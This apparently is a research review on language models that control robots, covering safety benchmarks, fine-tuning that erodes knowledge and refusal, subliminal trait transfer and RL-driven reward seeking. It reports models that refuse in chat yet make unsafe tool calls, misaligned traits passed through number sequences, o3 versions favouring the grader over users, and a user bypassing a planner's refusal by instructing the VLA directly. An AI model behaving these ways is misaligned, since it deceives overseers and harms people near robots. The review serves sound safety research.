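The well-known tests for robots mostly measure a model's judgement. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked language models which tasks would be acceptable for a robot. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. For example, the models often found it acceptable for a robot to take away a person's wheelchair or cane.

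Google DeepMind tests its robotics models on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether actions in everyday and hazardous situations are desirable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They also gave models a "constitution", a written list of rules for robots. With the best version, a model gave the desired answer 84.3% of the time. Google DeepMind later expanded the benchmark and added questions about videos.

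These are useful tests of whether a model can recognise a dangerous action. They don't compare refusal rates for the same request in chat and in a robot, and a model can judge an action correctly but still act wrongly, as some models did when they wrote a refusal and made the call anyway. A closer equivalent of Gupta's experiment would give a model the same request in chat and while it controls a simulated robot, then record whether the robot starts the task.

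### An unchanged model with ready-made skills

To connect a language model to a robot, engineers can either leave the model unchanged and let it call skills the robot already has, or fine-tune it to output motor commands.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, left the model unchanged. Their system, from Stanford and Caltech, lets OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra direct a Unitree G1 humanoid. Many humanoids use a vision-language model to plan, a VLA to turn the plan into commands, and a controller to coordinate the body. HomeBody leaves out the VLA:

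1. The robot explores a room, moving to viewpoints that Astra chooses.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which later helps it locate things that are out of view.
3. Given a task, Astra calls a skill, such as navigating, picking something up, placing it or opening a drawer.
4. The skill reports whether it worked, and Astra uses the report and new images to decide what to do next.

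In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags on the island and threw away spoiled cartons. When someone asked for their medicine, it used stored images to find the right drawer and handed them the medicine.

None of this required further training of Astra, so it kept what it had already learned. The skills encode how to move, as the controller does in waypoint navigation. A different robot with equivalent skills could in principle use the same planner.

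*Know Your Body* (2026) gives an unchanged model finer control of a robot. The model can query the software about how parts of the robot's body relate to one another, then propose waypoints for a fingertip or the edge of a tool. It also keeps rules from earlier experience, but the software checks that a rule fits the current body before applying it. This check should prevent a rule learned with one gripper from carrying over unnoticed to another. General models are still limited as controllers, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than OmniAct at directing unfamiliar arms.

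A model can behave differently in a new setting even when its weights stay the same. Gupta and colleagues did not retrain their five models between chat and tool use either, yet all five made unsafe tool calls after refusing in chat. HomeBody's two published tasks are harmless, so they don't show whether Astra would refuse harmful tasks when directing a robot.

A robot can cause harm even if every skill in its library is safe. For example, it could take away someone's cane by picking it up and putting it down elsewhere, both ordinary household actions. Preventing this requires judging the whole task, which is the language model's responsibility in HomeBody.

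### What a model can lose when it learns to move

Fine-tuning a model to output motor commands changes its weights. Robot recordings contain far fewer objects, places and sentences than the web, and training on them alone rewards only accurate actions, so it doesn't correct the model if it forgets how to answer questions about pictures.

He and Xu list this erosion of a model's semantic abilities among the known problems of current robot training. One of their sources is *ChatVLA* (2025), in which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe how robot training overwrites learned links between images and text. To counter this, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues taught their model control first, gradually brought back image-and-text data, and gave the two kinds of task partly separate sections of the network. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, the model scored about six times as high as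 ECoT, an earlier VLA.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, traced part of the damage to a common design. Robots need smooth movements, so engineers often attach an *action expert*, a new network that produces continuous commands, to the pretrained model. The action expert starts with random weights, and training adjusts the pretrained model to reduce the action expert's errors. The pretrained model therefore changes to suit a network that has not yet learned anything. Driess and colleagues found that this slows training and reduces how much of the pretrained model's knowledge the robot can use.

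Their solution has three parts:

- The pretrained model learns to predict robot actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, in the same way as it predicts words.
- It continues to practise on images and text.
- The action expert reads the pretrained model's internal activity, but a block called a *stop-gradient* prevents the expert's corrections from travelling back.

Training changes the pretrained model's weights only to reduce errors in words and action symbols, and the action expert's weights only to reduce errors in continuous movement. The robot trained faster and followed instructions better than when movement errors also changed the pretrained model's weights. But protecting the pretrained model's knowledge does not ensure that the robot uses it. The public version of π0.5 was trained this way, and after further fine-tuning it still often ignored changed instructions in familiar scenes.

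In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) described robot movements in ordinary words to make the robot data more like the data the model had already been trained on. This allowed them to fine-tune a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The resulting model could control a robot and kept much of its ability to answer questions about images.

All three methods aim to preserve knowledge, but refusal may need its own test, because fine-tuning can weaken it even when the data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this for chat models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), although harmful data weakened refusal more. Retention tests, as He and Xu describe them, cover earlier tasks and semantic abilities. A robot could pass them and still be less likely to refuse harmful requests than before.

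A policy that outputs only motor commands also has no obvious way to decline a request. It could keep still, but recorded demonstrations nearly always show someone carrying out the request, so the policy has hardly any examples of keeping still in response to an instruction. If the robot has a separate planner, it can refuse before any command reaches the VLA, but a user who can instruct the VLA directly bypasses that safeguard.

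### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A robot model can also acquire traits from another model's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on what remained. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about a tenth of the time.

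The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about small training steps. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount δ. If J describes how the outputs on the number task respond to each weight, the teacher's outputs have changed by about Jδ. One small step of training the student to match them changes the student's weights by

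Δ ≈ η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then Δ · δ ≈ η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. To this approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates this. Both weights start at zero, the model's output on the number task is w₁ + w₂, and w₂ alone determines its preference for owls. Training raises the teacher's w₂ to 0.4, which also raises its number output to 0.4. A student with the same starting point learns to match that output by raising both weights to 0.2, so its preference for owls increases. A student from a different base model, whose number output is w₁ − w₂, matches the teacher equally well by moving w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to −0.2, which reduces its preference for owls.

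This matters for a change of body mainly because of where the training data comes from. Suppose a company uses its chat model to write plans or labels for robot recordings, then trains a robot model built on the same base model on those plans or labels. The robot model might pick up the chat model's traits, including good conduct as well as bad, even if no filter could find them in the text.

The result provides little evidence about Ai and colleagues' thousand walking teachers. If the teachers and student start from different weights, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a teacher's fault could reach the student only through the movements the student copies. Cloud and colleagues' students also learned and answered in text or similar symbols, so their work did not test whether a trait acquired this way would affect motor commands.

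### Traits that reinforcement learning favours

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait without a teacher if attempts that show the trait earn more reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats a related problem with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is either present or absent, the pressure on it is proportional to the covariance between trait and reward:

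p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the trait, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the others. If attempts with the trait earn 0.2 more on average, the pressure is 0.018 when 10% of attempts show it and 0.05 when 50% do. The trait does not have to cause the extra reward. In a simulated example, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common. In CoinRun, running to the right likewise tended to accompany rewarded actions.

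If no attempt ever shows the trait, p is zero and so is the pressure. A robot that practises only harmless tasks never has a reason to refuse, so this kind of selection neither strengthens nor weakens its refusals. The refusals can still change as a side effect, because a neural network uses the same weights for many purposes.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the total amount of computing fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, that is, working out what the grader will score highly and doing it. Variety could matter because it leaves less practice for skills specific to one environment. If 1,000 practice attempts are spread evenly, such a skill gets 100 attempts with 10 environments but only 10 with 100 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

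*Physics of RL*, an earlier post that models the same idea, sets out conditions that the prediction depends on. Seeking reward has to bring better results on average than skills specific to each environment, and what the model learns about seeking reward has to transfer between environments at least as well as those skills do. The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing for a model that also thinks about reward.

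Experiments on language models have given mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. In this separating test, the later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. The blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Neither experiment varied the diversity of training while keeping the amount of computing fixed, as a test of the prediction would require.

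If the prediction holds for bodies as well as tasks, practising with many arms should favour strategies that work with all of them. This would discourage memorizing joint angles, but it would not favour reaching for the cup over doing whatever the scoring software counts as reaching it, since both work with any arm. Varied bodies could therefore make the learned strategy more general without making it the intended one. The argument applies only to training with a reward, not to imitation learning.
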